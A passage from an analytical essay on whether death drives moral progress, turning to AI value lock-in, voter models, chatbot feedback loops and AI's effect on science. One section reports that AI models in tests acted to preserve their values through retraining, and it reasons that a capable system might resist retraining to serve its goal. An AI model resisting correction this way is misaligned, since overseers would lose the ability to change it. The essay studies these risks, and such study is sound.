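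When opinion changes almost entirely because younger people grew up with different norms, as it did on sex outside marriage, the trend doesn't help us decide who was right. Older people may have been stubborn, or they may have heard the arguments and found them weak. This is a problem for anyone who credits death with moral progress, because the changes that depended most on older people dying are also the ones we have least independent reason to call progress.

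Jonas could reply that renewal is good in itself. He accepted that youth brings clumsiness and folly as well as curiosity. But renewal can also bring new forms of cruelty, which someone who values moral change has no reason to welcome.

### Memory, and the dispute over democracy

When a generation dies, a society also loses its first-hand memory of what went wrong. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, a 2024 paper on the wish to end ageing, quotes the sociologist Steve Fuller's remark that breaks in the history of thought have often needed people "unburdened with the experience of their elders." But sometimes that experience is worth keeping. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in *Depression Babies* (2011) that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns took less financial risk, even decades later. Later generations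 knew about the crash of 1929 only second-hand.

Political scientists have argued about whether support for democracy is fading in this way. In *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk used the World Values Survey, in which people rated from 1 to 10 how important it was to them to live in a democracy. Among Americans born before the Second World War, 72 per cent chose 10, compared with only about 30 per cent of those born since 1980. Foa and Mounk found similar, often smaller, gaps in other long-established democracies.

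Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, objected that counting only the tens exaggerates the difference. Most of the young people who didn't choose 10 still chose a high number, and the gap was much smaller when he compared average scores. In a hypothetical case where 72 per cent of the old and 30 per cent of the young choose 10, and everyone else chooses 8, the averages are 9.4 and 8.6. A 42-point gap in the share choosing 10 becomes a gap of less than one point on the scale. But the share choosing 10 may be what matters in a crisis, if people who choose 8 are more willing than those who choose 10 to accept a leader who ignores the courts.

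Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel made a different objection in *The Myth of Deconsolidation* (2017), arguing that young people had also been less attached to democracy in earlier surveys and had become more attached as they aged. The question about living in a democracy dates only from 2005, so on its own it can't separate an age effect from a cohort effect. But Foa and Mounk also had an older question. In 1995, 16 per cent of Americans in their late teens and early twenties thought democracy a bad system for their country, and in 2011, 24 per cent of people that age did. Comparing people of the same age rules out ageing as the cause of this rise, but events could still have contributed. The cohort born in the 1970s had moved from 16 to 20 per cent by 2011, so perhaps half the rise was a change in opinion across the whole country.

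Alexander and Welzel also pointed out that younger cohorts hold more liberal values, such as support for equality between the sexes. They regard these values as a better foundation for democracy than professed support for it. If they are right, replacement is strengthening democracy in the long run. If Foa and Mounk are right, longer lives would have kept more of democracy's firmest supporters in the electorate. Researchers still disagree about which way newcomers are moving opinion on something as important as democracy, so it would be rash to base a case against longer lives on the assumption that newcomers improve opinion.

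### Term limits, rival firms and the deaths of rulers

In *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, a later interview with Walker, Fukuyama said that without generational turnover "you'd never have social change." That is too strong, because most of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relationships came from people changing their minds. But where change came mostly from generational replacement, it might have taken much longer in a longer-lived society.

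Death removes voters, and it also removes the people in charge, who can delay change long after most others want it. Societies have other ways of replacing leaders. A writer for Econlib, an economics website, answers Fukuyama by arguing that when an ageing chief executive refuses to give younger people a chance, they start a competing firm. This works less well where there can be only one institution. Young judges can't set up a rival supreme court, but a legislature can limit the judges' terms. Retirement rules do the same for professors. None of these measures removes anyone's vote. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 140, the median adult would be 80, and no democracy could easily correct for that with rules about who holds office.

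In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared countries' economic growth in the years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who had died in office from illness or accident since the Second World War. As with the star scientists, the timing of these deaths had little to do with how well the country was doing. A good leader's death might slow growth and a bad leader's might speed it up, so the average change could be zero even if every leader mattered a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than those in ordinary years.

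Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after leaders died in autocracies, but they found no detectable effect in democracies. China's growth rose after Mao died in 1976, but the test would also have counted a collapse, so the study is not evidence that leaders' deaths improve things. Economic growth is also not the same as moral opinion, but the contrast suggests that institutions determine how much depends on one person's death. Where parties, courts and elections limit a leader, the successor changes little. Where nothing limits a leader, change may have to wait until that leader dies.

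Some rulers can abolish term limits, and they are the ones whose deaths matter most. China's legislature removed the limit on the presidency in 2018, and a 2020 constitutional change allows Vladimir Putin to stay in office until 2036. Friedman worries that if ageing were cured, a careful enough dictator could rule for ever. Broderick (2002), in the mailing-list post *Disasterbation from Fukuyama*, agreed with a correspondent that Fukuyama was badly placed to complain about ageing dictators, because there should be none if history leads to liberal democracy, as he had claimed.

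Most dictators lose power before they die, but a commenter on *Against Immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this only somewhat reassuring because the danger comes from the few who last. If 95 of 100 dictators each had a 10 per cent chance of losing power every year, the other five had a 1 per cent chance, and none of them aged, then after fifty years an average of fewer than one of the 95 would still be in power, compared with about three of the five. Curing ageing would therefore mainly prolong the most secure dictatorships. This is the best case for the claim that nothing except death works fast enough, though it applies to only a handful of people.

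### Letting people die to change opinion

Even if death does speed up progress, it does so by killing everyone, including reformers and people with no influence on events. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io, presents a thought experiment in which everyone in the world, including an evil dictator, has a slow, fatal disease that stands for ageing. Few people would oppose developing a cure just to make sure the dictator died.

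Davis argues that if longer lives are bad because they slow progress, shorter lives should speed it up, yet nobody proposes cutting life expectancy to 50 for the sake of fresh thinking. A participant in the discussion of *Against Immortality* similarly argues that people who wouldn't press either a button to lengthen life or one to shorten it need to explain why the present length is the best.

The President's Council anticipated this, and said it would not favour shortening lives even if that were possible. One reasonable explanation for treating shortening and lengthening differently is that people have planned their lives around the years they expect, and shortening lives would break those plans. But that doesn't show that lengthening lives would do harm.

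History provides a rough test. Americans who were 20 in 1900 could expect to live to about 63, and those who were 20 in 2000 to about 78. American attitudes to race, women and sex changed enormously over that century, even though adult life grew by about a third. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 reply to sceptics of longer lives, points out that social structures have also changed repeatedly as lives lengthened, with people marrying later and divorcing more. Schooling, wealth and the law changed too, so we can't tell whether attitudes would have changed faster if lives had stayed short. Other forces easily outweighed any slowing caused by the extra fifteen years, but they might not outweigh the effect of an extra sixty.

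The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life goes to fewer, longer-lived people, so he finds no justification for rich countries to spend health budgets on extending the normal lifespan. He argues only for refusing to fund research, which is a smaller wrong than withholding a treatment that exists. Zhuang Zhuang Han and João Pedro de Magalhães take the opposite side in *The ethics case for longevity science*, which de Magalhães discussed in an interview with the Lifespan Research Institute. They give people who already exist priority over abstract future populations. On that view, a patient whom doctors could have saved has a complaint that a child who is never born because others live longer does not.

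In the earlier invented case, where support among new adults rises by half a point a year, doubling adult life leaves average support 15 points lower, so every reform that needs a majority comes about thirty years later. Each person also gains sixty years of life, which for most people would be a good trade even if they cared a lot about the reform. It looks worse to someone enslaved or imprisoned under the old law, because thirty more years of that could outweigh a longer life afterwards. People in that position would have the strongest grounds for objecting to life extension, and also for demanding that the living change the law sooner.

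## The argument that lasting AI systems could freeze prevailing views

Longer human lives would slow generational replacement, but long-lived people could still change their minds. An AI system need not age, and its owner can also keep it from changing. Since about 2020, several researchers have argued that if such systems gain enough influence, the values people build into them could stay dominant long after people would otherwise have adopted different ones.

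### Four ways an AI system can last

People who make this argument have different kinds of persistence in mind, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched:

- Someone may keep using the same model. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and whoever holds the file can run the model unchanged decades later.
- An operator may run thousands of identical copies at once and keep spares in several places, so that losing any one machine makes no difference.
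- Developers may pass values from an old model to a new one, by training the new model on text the old one wrote or by giving both the same written instructions about how to behave.
- A government or company may give an AI system a standing role, such as interpreting a treaty, which continues whichever model fills it.

Values can be passed on and roles can continue even if no single AI system survives, just as a church can keep its doctrine for centuries even though each of its priests dies.

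### How values could outlast the people who chose them

The idea that technology can fix values in place is older than AI. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) gives two examples from city planning. Robert Moses built low bridges in New York that blocked public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to richer areas, though historians dispute whether he intended this. Baron Haussmann built wide boulevards in Paris along which troops could move against protesters. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that designers can build a richer set of values into an AI system than into a bridge, because the system makes decisions. In a footnote, they ask what happens when a whole society is morally mistaken, and whether it could find its blind spots before they carry over into AI.

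*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values without loss and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible and says little about how likely it is. It defines global value lock-in as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

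Writing already preserves old views, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. A stored AI system could apply its original values to new cases. Its owner could also protect it from decay by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given place between checks, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in a hundred million. The copies would have to be kept far apart, because an earthquake could damage every copy in one building.

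Human institutions also drift because their staff have their own wishes and eventually leave. AI systems could replace those people if developers learned to give a system exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem should be solvable with enough time, partly because a dominant institution could use methods too slow and expensive for a company with competitors.

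Perfect storage doesn't stop a system's values from shifting as it learns about the world. To limit this drift, the three researchers suggest often resetting systems to an earlier state. When an unfamiliar question came up, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, give each the facts in a different order, and compare their answers. This is Mannheim's fresh contact in reverse, because each new arrival has the old attitudes and no later experience. An institution that feared drift even more could forbid philosophy. The researchers are confident about storage and less so about preventing drift, though they think an institution could, more likely than not, practically eliminate it.

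### What MacAskill adds

The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares society to molten glass that people can shape until it sets. He argues that AGI could be immortal because software can be copied exactly and moved to new machines. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats several of his premises as contentious, including that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity.

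MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he calls death a natural brake on entrenched values. He imagines a Stalin who trained an AI system to imitate him closely and then filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of it. He also applies Planck's remark to morality, suggesting that moral progress may need new people whose parents can't fully determine their views. If so, it could stop once people can design their successors. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and their makers would choose their preferences, so a dictator would not need to spy on a population designed to agree with him.

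It is uncertain how much death has kept views from becoming entrenched. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true if most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing and if one-party states rarely change course until a leader dies.

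Public opinion has often shifted more through people changing their minds (conversion) than through older people dying, as it did on same-sex relationships. The case for lock-in therefore depends at least as much on AI systems keeping the same views as on their not dying. In the replacement formula, longer human lives increase only T, the length of adult life, whereas an AI system that lasts forever and never changes its views makes T infinite and V, the effect of conversion, zero.

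A capable system might also have a reason to resist conversion. If its only aim is to protect a forest and its owners want to retrain it to produce timber, avoiding the retraining serves that aim, because retraining would leave less forest. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that AI models in tests have already acted to keep their values through retraining. People in power can reason the same way about their own values, and MacAskill thinks that leaving the future open could seem reckless to them. For example, a liberal who gives up control may be making room for fascists.

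He thinks temporary control could become permanent. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 per cent at every stage, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages and will eventually lose power. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing it.

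Locked-in values can do harm without being cruel, because they may neglect concerns that people have not yet recognised. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of a system designed in 2026 that might put too little weight on the possibility that digital minds are conscious, and be too entrenched to change when people see the mistake in 2050. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) claims more broadly that any fixed choice of morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot". That is true of a fixed rule, but less clearly true of a system whose original values include a way of revising them.

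### What a few fixed members do to an average

Lock-in on a global scale would be an extreme case. AI systems with a small, fixed share of influence would have a smaller effect, which simple arithmetic can show. If fixed members hold a share z of the weight and their support for some reform stays at f, while everyone else's support is s, then

average support = z × f + (1 − z) × s

Suppose the fixed members hold a tenth of the weight and their support stays at 20 per cent, while support among everyone else rises from 20 to 80 per cent over 60 years. Average support then reaches 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 74 per cent. It rises by 0.9 points a year instead of one, a difference few people would notice, and the reform still has an easy majority.

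The fixed members' share of the weight matters more than how stubborn they are. If that share grew to half, the average would fall from 74 to 50 per cent without anyone changing their mind. A society that slowly hands decisions to systems with old values could move backwards in this way even as its people's views kept advancing.

This calculation assumes that nobody listens to the fixed members. Voter models, which physicists use to study how populations reach agreement, assume instead that people copy one another. In the basic version, each member holds view A or view B, and at every step a random member copies the view of another random member. Physicists call members who never change "zealots". (In the earliest versions they could waver and then return to their favourite view, according to a review, *Opinion dynamics* (2025).)

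Let z be the share of zealots, all of whom hold A. Let a be the share of ordinary members who hold A, and b the share who hold B. In one round, in which each member copies once on average, a × b members move from A to B and b × (a + z) move from B to A. The change in B's share is

ab − b(a + z) = −zb

So B loses a fraction z of its remaining supporters every round, however popular it was at first. With 10 per cent zealots, B loses half its supporters in about seven rounds. With 1 per cent, it takes about 69. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) shows that in this model any fixed share of zealots on one side, however small, brings a very large population to consensus.

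Removing the zealots afterwards may not restore disagreement, because once everyone holds A, there is nobody left from whom to copy B. *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (2016) reports that, in a whole class of models, the consensus survives even when the share of zealots falls to zero. Similarly, withdrawing an AI system that had won everyone over might not bring back the earlier disagreement.

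People don't copy at random, however, and small changes to the copying rule make a large difference. Suppose an ordinary member switches only after hearing the opposite view from two random people. With 10 per cent zealots and no other supporters at first, support for A settles at about 11.5 per cent, so the zealots persuade hardly anyone. They win only if A starts with more than about 44 per cent support, or if zealots make up more than about 17 per cent of the population. *Breaking coexistence* likewise finds that in some models zealots need a critical share to win. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) notes that, in a related model, the time to reach consensus grows exponentially with population size when the committed group is below the critical share, and only logarithmically when it is above. In a large country, a group below that share would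 therefore have practically no effect.

Independent thought also protects minority views. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) studies populations whose members sometimes switch views without copying anyone. If one ordinary member in twenty does so each round, B keeps 22.5 per cent support when zealots make up 10 per cent of the population, instead of losing all of it. Without the zealots, B would have half the population.

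These models do not specify how long a round takes. Repeated interviews suggest that, on most questions, few adults lastingly change their view in any two years, so a round among adults could take decades. Young people forming their first views would be quicker to influence. For an AI system that many people consult, z is best read as the share of occasions on which people take a view from it, which can be much larger than its share of the population.

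### Models that retire within months

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but people keep altering it, and it stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson thinks lock-in would require one power with stable values to take over the world, and he doubts this will happen soon.

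Firms and nations are imperfect comparisons because their members come and go, and AI staff would remove that source of change. Software is a better comparison, since it shows that a thing can last and still change when its owners have reasons to change it. But past instability doesn't prove that views will keep changing. MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball comes to rest. Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes.

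Current AI models look even less like immortal rulers. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. OpenAI released the model only in April (Jin, *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию*, 2026). Developers will still be able to use it through OpenAI's programming interface, but most users will move to successors after about six months. The same turnover takes about 120 times as long in a human population with 60-year adult lives.

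AI models are replaced much more often than human generations, but turnover only makes change possible and does not cause it, as Ryder said of human cohorts. The amount of change depends on how far each model's values differ from those of the model before.

New AI models can inherit views from their predecessors in several ways. Developers train them on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal written by earlier models. Developers also use older models to write training examples, grade answers and produce code. Documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how developers want their systems to behave. A new model trained on the same document as its predecessors has as little fresh contact with its culture as a child whose school has used the same catechism for generations.

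Suppose a new model appears every six months, and its position on some question is a weighted average of its predecessor's position, with weight h, and the current public's, with weight 1 − h. If h is 0.9, half of any gap between model and public closes in a little over three years, and only 12 per cent remains after ten. If h is 0.99, closing half the gap takes about 34 years. On these assumptions, rapid turnover helps models catch up with the public unless inheritance is almost complete. This also requires the public's view to be independent of the models, which it won't be if people have learned their opinions from chatbots.

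Developers can copy written value statements without any loss, so a new model can inherit all of its predecessor's stated values. But a company can also rewrite a paragraph and give the next model a new opinion, which then reaches every user much faster than anyone could change the views of a million sixty-year-olds. Views stay frozen in this way only as long as the people in charge choose not to edit the text. Their control could therefore bring sudden changes that the public never chose, as well as stagnation.

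Retiring individual models is a weaker answer to this concern when an AI system holds a standing role. If a ministry lets an AI system decide appeals and always uses the latest version, the models change but the system keeps its authority. If the system also helps choose and test its successor, it resembles a court that appoints its own judges. Turnover in such a court would tend to preserve its views, as it does in any organisation that recruits people like its existing members.

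One reader of MacAskill's post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, which summarises his argument, thinks that designing new minds would make values less stable. This could well be right if many rival designers made different choices, but it could well be wrong if one designer made them all.

### Keeping the values open to change

Even if an AI system's values are easy to edit, they won't change unless someone has a reason to edit them. *Taking Turing by Surprise* (2018), a paper on machines in morally sensitive roles, separated three tasks for designers: identifying suitable values, building them in, and creating a mechanism for changing them. The paper argues that most work had neglected the third. A developer could commit to revising its value statement on a fixed schedule, publish the changes, and require an active decision to keep each controversial provision,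 so that old text doesn't survive just because nobody got round to discussing it.

Even with scheduled reviews, the same few employees could confirm the same views every year, perhaps after asking the current model for advice. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue for including the people whom AI affects, and these people could bring in new considerations. The argument draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that each person has only part of the truth. But wider participation can't correct an error that everyone shares, and it may slow a change that a minority is right about.

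MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, count path-dependence among the reasons to care about the character that companies give their systems now. In an interview with Robert Wiblin the same year, MacAskill said he preferred systems with some general concern for others to systems that promote a particular moral view. Such systems could help users reflect on their own values. If this worked, a long-lived model would leave users free to disagree with it, though it would still influence them through the questions it asked and the objections it mentioned.

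Using several independent models would prevent any one model's views from becoming universal. In the basic voter model, if zealots for A make up a share p of the population and zealots for B a share q, support for A settles on average at p ÷ (p + q). Two equal groups therefore produce an even split on average, and groups of 8 and 2 per cent produce a split of 80 to 20. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) used such opposing groups to explain why large electorates never reach consensus. Disagreement survives, but the zealots still determine the average, which could be stuck at 80 per cent as firmly as at 100.

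The models would also have to be truly independent. Companies that train on the same web pages and on text from one another's models may sell different products with similar blind spots. Checking one model against another would catch random errors but miss the shared ones.

A government could protect variety by limiting the size of any one provider. MacAskill supports political experiments and limits on domination by any single country for similar reasons. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to restrain competition could lock in its own values, and that MacAskill overlooks this danger. MacAskill does acknowledge that preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in some institutions first, which he calls the lock-in paradox. They disagree about which is more dangerous, unregulated competition that rewards aggressive ideologies or a regulator with no rival. That seems hard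 to settle in general, though rules that many countries enforce separately seem safer than one world authority.

Time limits on delegated authority address standing roles more directly. A legislature could let an AI system decide tax disputes for five years, after which the power would return to officials unless the legislature voted to renew it. If the authority instead continued until someone voted to end it, a divided legislature would leave it in place. Finnveden and colleagues consider a related arrangement, an institution that only a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. They think this might be good, although it would need some of the same methods as a harsher lock-in.

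A term limit is of little use if nobody else can do the work when the term ends. After five years the officials may have retired, and the legislature may have to choose between renewing the system's powers and having no tax appeals. Governments would have to keep training people and give them some real cases. A group that can use its first term to weaken the courts will also find it easier to abolish the limit, as some rulers have done with their own.

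Training methods might help where institutions are slow. The most common way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *ProgressGym* (2024) argues that this builds in the moral blind spots of the people comparing the answers. It uses text from nine centuries, and language models fitted to successive periods, to train systems on moral change. It tests a "lifelong" method, which keeps updating the system as human preferences change, and an "extrapolative" method, which estimates where preferences are going and trains towards that point. It concludes that the problem is difficult but manageable. Some of its researchers have since studied the feedback loop between AI systems and their users, which affects any method that treats people's current views as independent evidence.

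Text from the thirteenth century records the views of the few people who could write, so a trend across centuries partly reflects the spread of literacy. A lifelong method doesn't need a long trend, but it can only follow public opinion, so it would not have helped an abolitionist in 1750. An extrapolative method might have helped if abolitionist opinion was already growing, but it assumes that a trend will continue and that its direction is right. A straight line through Gallup's figures for support of same-sex marriage in 2015 and 2022 reaches 77 per cent in 2026, twelve points above what Gallup found that May. It is unclear from the line alone whether the forecast was wrong about what is moral or only about what Americans would think.

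## What the evidence shows about AI and the range of opinion

The case for lock-in mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and researchers have begun to check whether chatbots make people's opinions more alike. They have found signs that they do, though the signs are clearer in what people write about than in what they believe. They have also found that AI can change adults' minds in 15 minutes, which could make generational replacement matter less.

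### How people could count their own views twice

The language model behind a chatbot learns what people think from their writing and their reactions to its answers, and it repeats some of this back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that users mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Suppose Ana thinks a new road in her town will cost £50 million. She asks a chatbot that has learned from her and her neighbours, and it gives a figure close to theirs. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain. The chatbot then learns from people whose certainty it has helped to increase.

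In the mathematical version, a group of N members, one of them the model, tries to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each member takes a measurement that contains some random error and combines it with what others report. Users hear only from the model, and the model hears from all the users. Members also report how confident they are, and listeners discount that confidence by a trust level. A trust level of 1 means accepting it in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. If the model trusts each user at level λ₁ and each user trusts the model at level λ₂, the confidence that users pass to the model comes back to them multiplied by

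(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

The factor N − 1 appears because the model adds up the confidence of all its users before returning a result. If the product is 1 or less, beliefs approach the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is greater than 1, they settle on something false that new measurements cannot correct.

Suppose 100 users and a model trust each other at a level of 0.05. The number of users times the two trust levels is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so each echo of a piece of evidence is a quarter as strong as the one before, and the echoes soon die away. If trust is 0.11 each way, the product is 1.21, and each echo is about a fifth stronger than the last. After ten trips round the loop, the original evidence has almost seven times its proper weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while the echoes grow exponentially, so the group in effect stops learning.

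"False" in this result means only that the group never reaches exactly the right answer. With 100 users and trust of 0.11, the equations imply that the frozen estimate would typically be wrong by about 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. That is about as accurate as pooling everyone's first dozen measurements and ignoring the rest. More trust freezes the estimate sooner and makes it less accurate. The model assumes that errors are independent. If the early measurements shared an error, for instance because everyone had read the same false report, the estimate could be much worse.

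The model fits moral questions less well, since nobody can take a noisy measurement of whether divorce is wrong. But a population could still give far too much weight to the moral views it happened to hold when the loop began.

With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough to cross the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that large groups cross it easily, because people trust each voice less as a group grows. If the model treated all its users together as a single source with a weight of 1, (N − 1) × λ₁ would equal 1 however many users it had. Beliefs would then go wrong only if people trusted the model more than they trusted themselves. So the danger depends heavily on how developers combine feedback from users, which the equations don't describe.

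AI systems could also learn to avoid double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to track the original source of each report. In a simulated feedback loop, each of three rounds added one report derived from the AI and up to three people repeating it without new evidence. The training reduced the resulting errors by an average of 65 to 91 per cent, depending on the model and the measure. However, the people in this test were simulated with formulas, and real people rarely say where they first heard something.

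### Simulated people and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 agents played by a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that could see all the agents' opinions and broadcast a summary of them. In each round, agents consulted the authority and revised their opinions according to a trust level the researchers assigned.

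The agents' opinions converged on all four topics, and the result held across eight runs. The groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the agents began in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and almost all were near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

That last result doesn't follow from the mathematical model, in which a group settles on a weighted average of its early evidence. Something else pushed the agents towards one end, perhaps a bias in GPT-4.1-Nano or the way it writes summaries. The agents were also all copies of one model, told to consult an authority, and had no friends, newspapers or new facts to draw on. The simulation shows that convergence can happen under those conditions, but people differ from the agents in most ways that would matter.

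The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over twelve months. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and broad clusters nearer the root. They focused on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

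The paper's main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The score is 1 if the concepts are always unrelated and 0 if they are always the same. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that the smallest cluster containing both typically has about a thousand concepts.

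Over the year, the diversity of these moral and political concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues considered whether people had moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but this would not explain the difference on moral and political subjects. Among light users of the chatbots, diversity also rose with use, possibly because people who found the answers unhelpful had stopped using them.

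The evidence is somewhat stronger around the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the loop exists, a version trained on more recent human text should speed up the narrowing. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each date. On other measures, the results for the last GPT-3.5 update were mixed.

The researchers also followed the heaviest 1 per cent of users, to check whether a change in who used the site had caused the drop. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Both were about 0.11 standard deviations per update, relative to the variation the analysis left unexplained. That is roughly a move from the 50th percentile of a population to the 46th, and the estimates are based on 227 people.

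These figures measure the range of subjects that people raise with a chatbot, and the range of opinion could change differently. Ten users who all asked about abortion would score low on diversity even if they held ten different views. The fall after an update might also reflect what the new version was good at. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred, and suggest a randomised trial in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers for some users.

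A few experiments have put people and language models in the same network, with conflicting results. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), an all-human network kept the widest spread of opinions, while a mixed one seemed to converge faster. But the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each, compared with 21 runs for AI-only networks. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a different experiment, in which participants revised stories. Groups of AI systems lost diversity, and mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

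Most of this work also assumes that everyone consults the same model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates a market in which people choose a model partly by its politics and each model adapts to its own audience's feedback. Models that start slightly to the left or right can then move further apart, and small early differences tend to last. Pooling feedback from all audiences suppresses the effect. On this account, AI might produce several groups that each confirm their own views, as people have long feared partisan media would. The population could stay divided while each group's views became harder to change.

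### Research with AI: fewer subjects or fewer views?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to recognise papers that use AI, and checked a sample of its decisions against those of experts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent. James Evans, one of the colleagues, also worked on the disputed study of ageing scientists in *Science*.

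Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also led their first research project 1.37 years earlier. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between scientists who take up AI and those who don't. The advantage held when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

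The abstract also says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This figure compares samples of AI papers with samples of other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has lost a twentieth of its subjects, which papers making up less than 1 per cent of the literature could hardly have caused. Hao and colleagues gave each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers of each kind from a field, measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers.

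A single odd paper can determine that distance, so the measure is fragile. But AI papers were also more concentrated on particular subjects within each field, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. The main reason seems to be that scientists apply AI where plenty of data already exist. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

The other headline figure is a 22 per cent fall in scientists' "engagement with one another", measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier study also cite each other. Among 100 papers citing the same study, there are 4,950 pairs that could be linked in this way. If about 9 per cent of them are, as in the pairs that Hao and colleagues sampled, there are roughly 430 links, and a 22 per cent fall would leave about 340. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on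 one popular problem without building on each other's papers. Some pairs of papers that did not cite each other covered almost the same ground.

I don't think either figure shows that scientists' views have narrowed. Two laboratories can study the same protein and reach opposite conclusions, and a field can cover many subjects while everyone in it shares one theory. Researchers who don't read each other's work might disagree for longer, because nobody notices that their findings conflict. A loss of subjects could still affect views later, because if few people study the questions that lack data, fewer results will contradict the prevailing theory.

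Most of the papers also offer little evidence about chatbots, because the common methods included sorting data and recognising images, which do not involve expressing opinions. Hao and colleagues treat the years since 2023, when researchers began to use language models widely, as a separate period and describe their results for it as preliminary.

The study's findings on careers are more relevant to generational replacement. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior members (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. If AI does work that used to go to students, fields will take in fewer of the newcomers that replacement depends on. But the junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become leaders, and the established scientists on AI papers had careers about 11 per cent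 shorter than those on other papers. AI could reduce the number of entrants while speeding up promotion for those who get in, and the data don't show which effect would matter more.

### Which papers language models recommend

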